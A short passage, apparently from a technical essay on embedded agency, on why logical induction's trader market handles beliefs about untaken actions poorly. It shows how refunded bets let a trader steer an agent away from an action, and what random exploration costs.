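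| Sound conditional beliefs about untaken acts | None in general; Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the need for them | A way to learn the model with a slot for the agent's act |

Logical induction comes closest to meeting the first three requirements together, but its market does not extend easily to the fourth. Suppose an agent consults traders about how well A would turn out, and refunds their bets if it does not choose A. A trader can bet heavily, and wrongly, that A would be a disaster. The agent then chooses B, and the trader gets its money back. If the agent chose A at random one time in a hundred, the trader would lose money on those occasions. But the agent would also face the consequences of its random choices, and if A is "approve this untested successor", it may be unable to correct a mistake.
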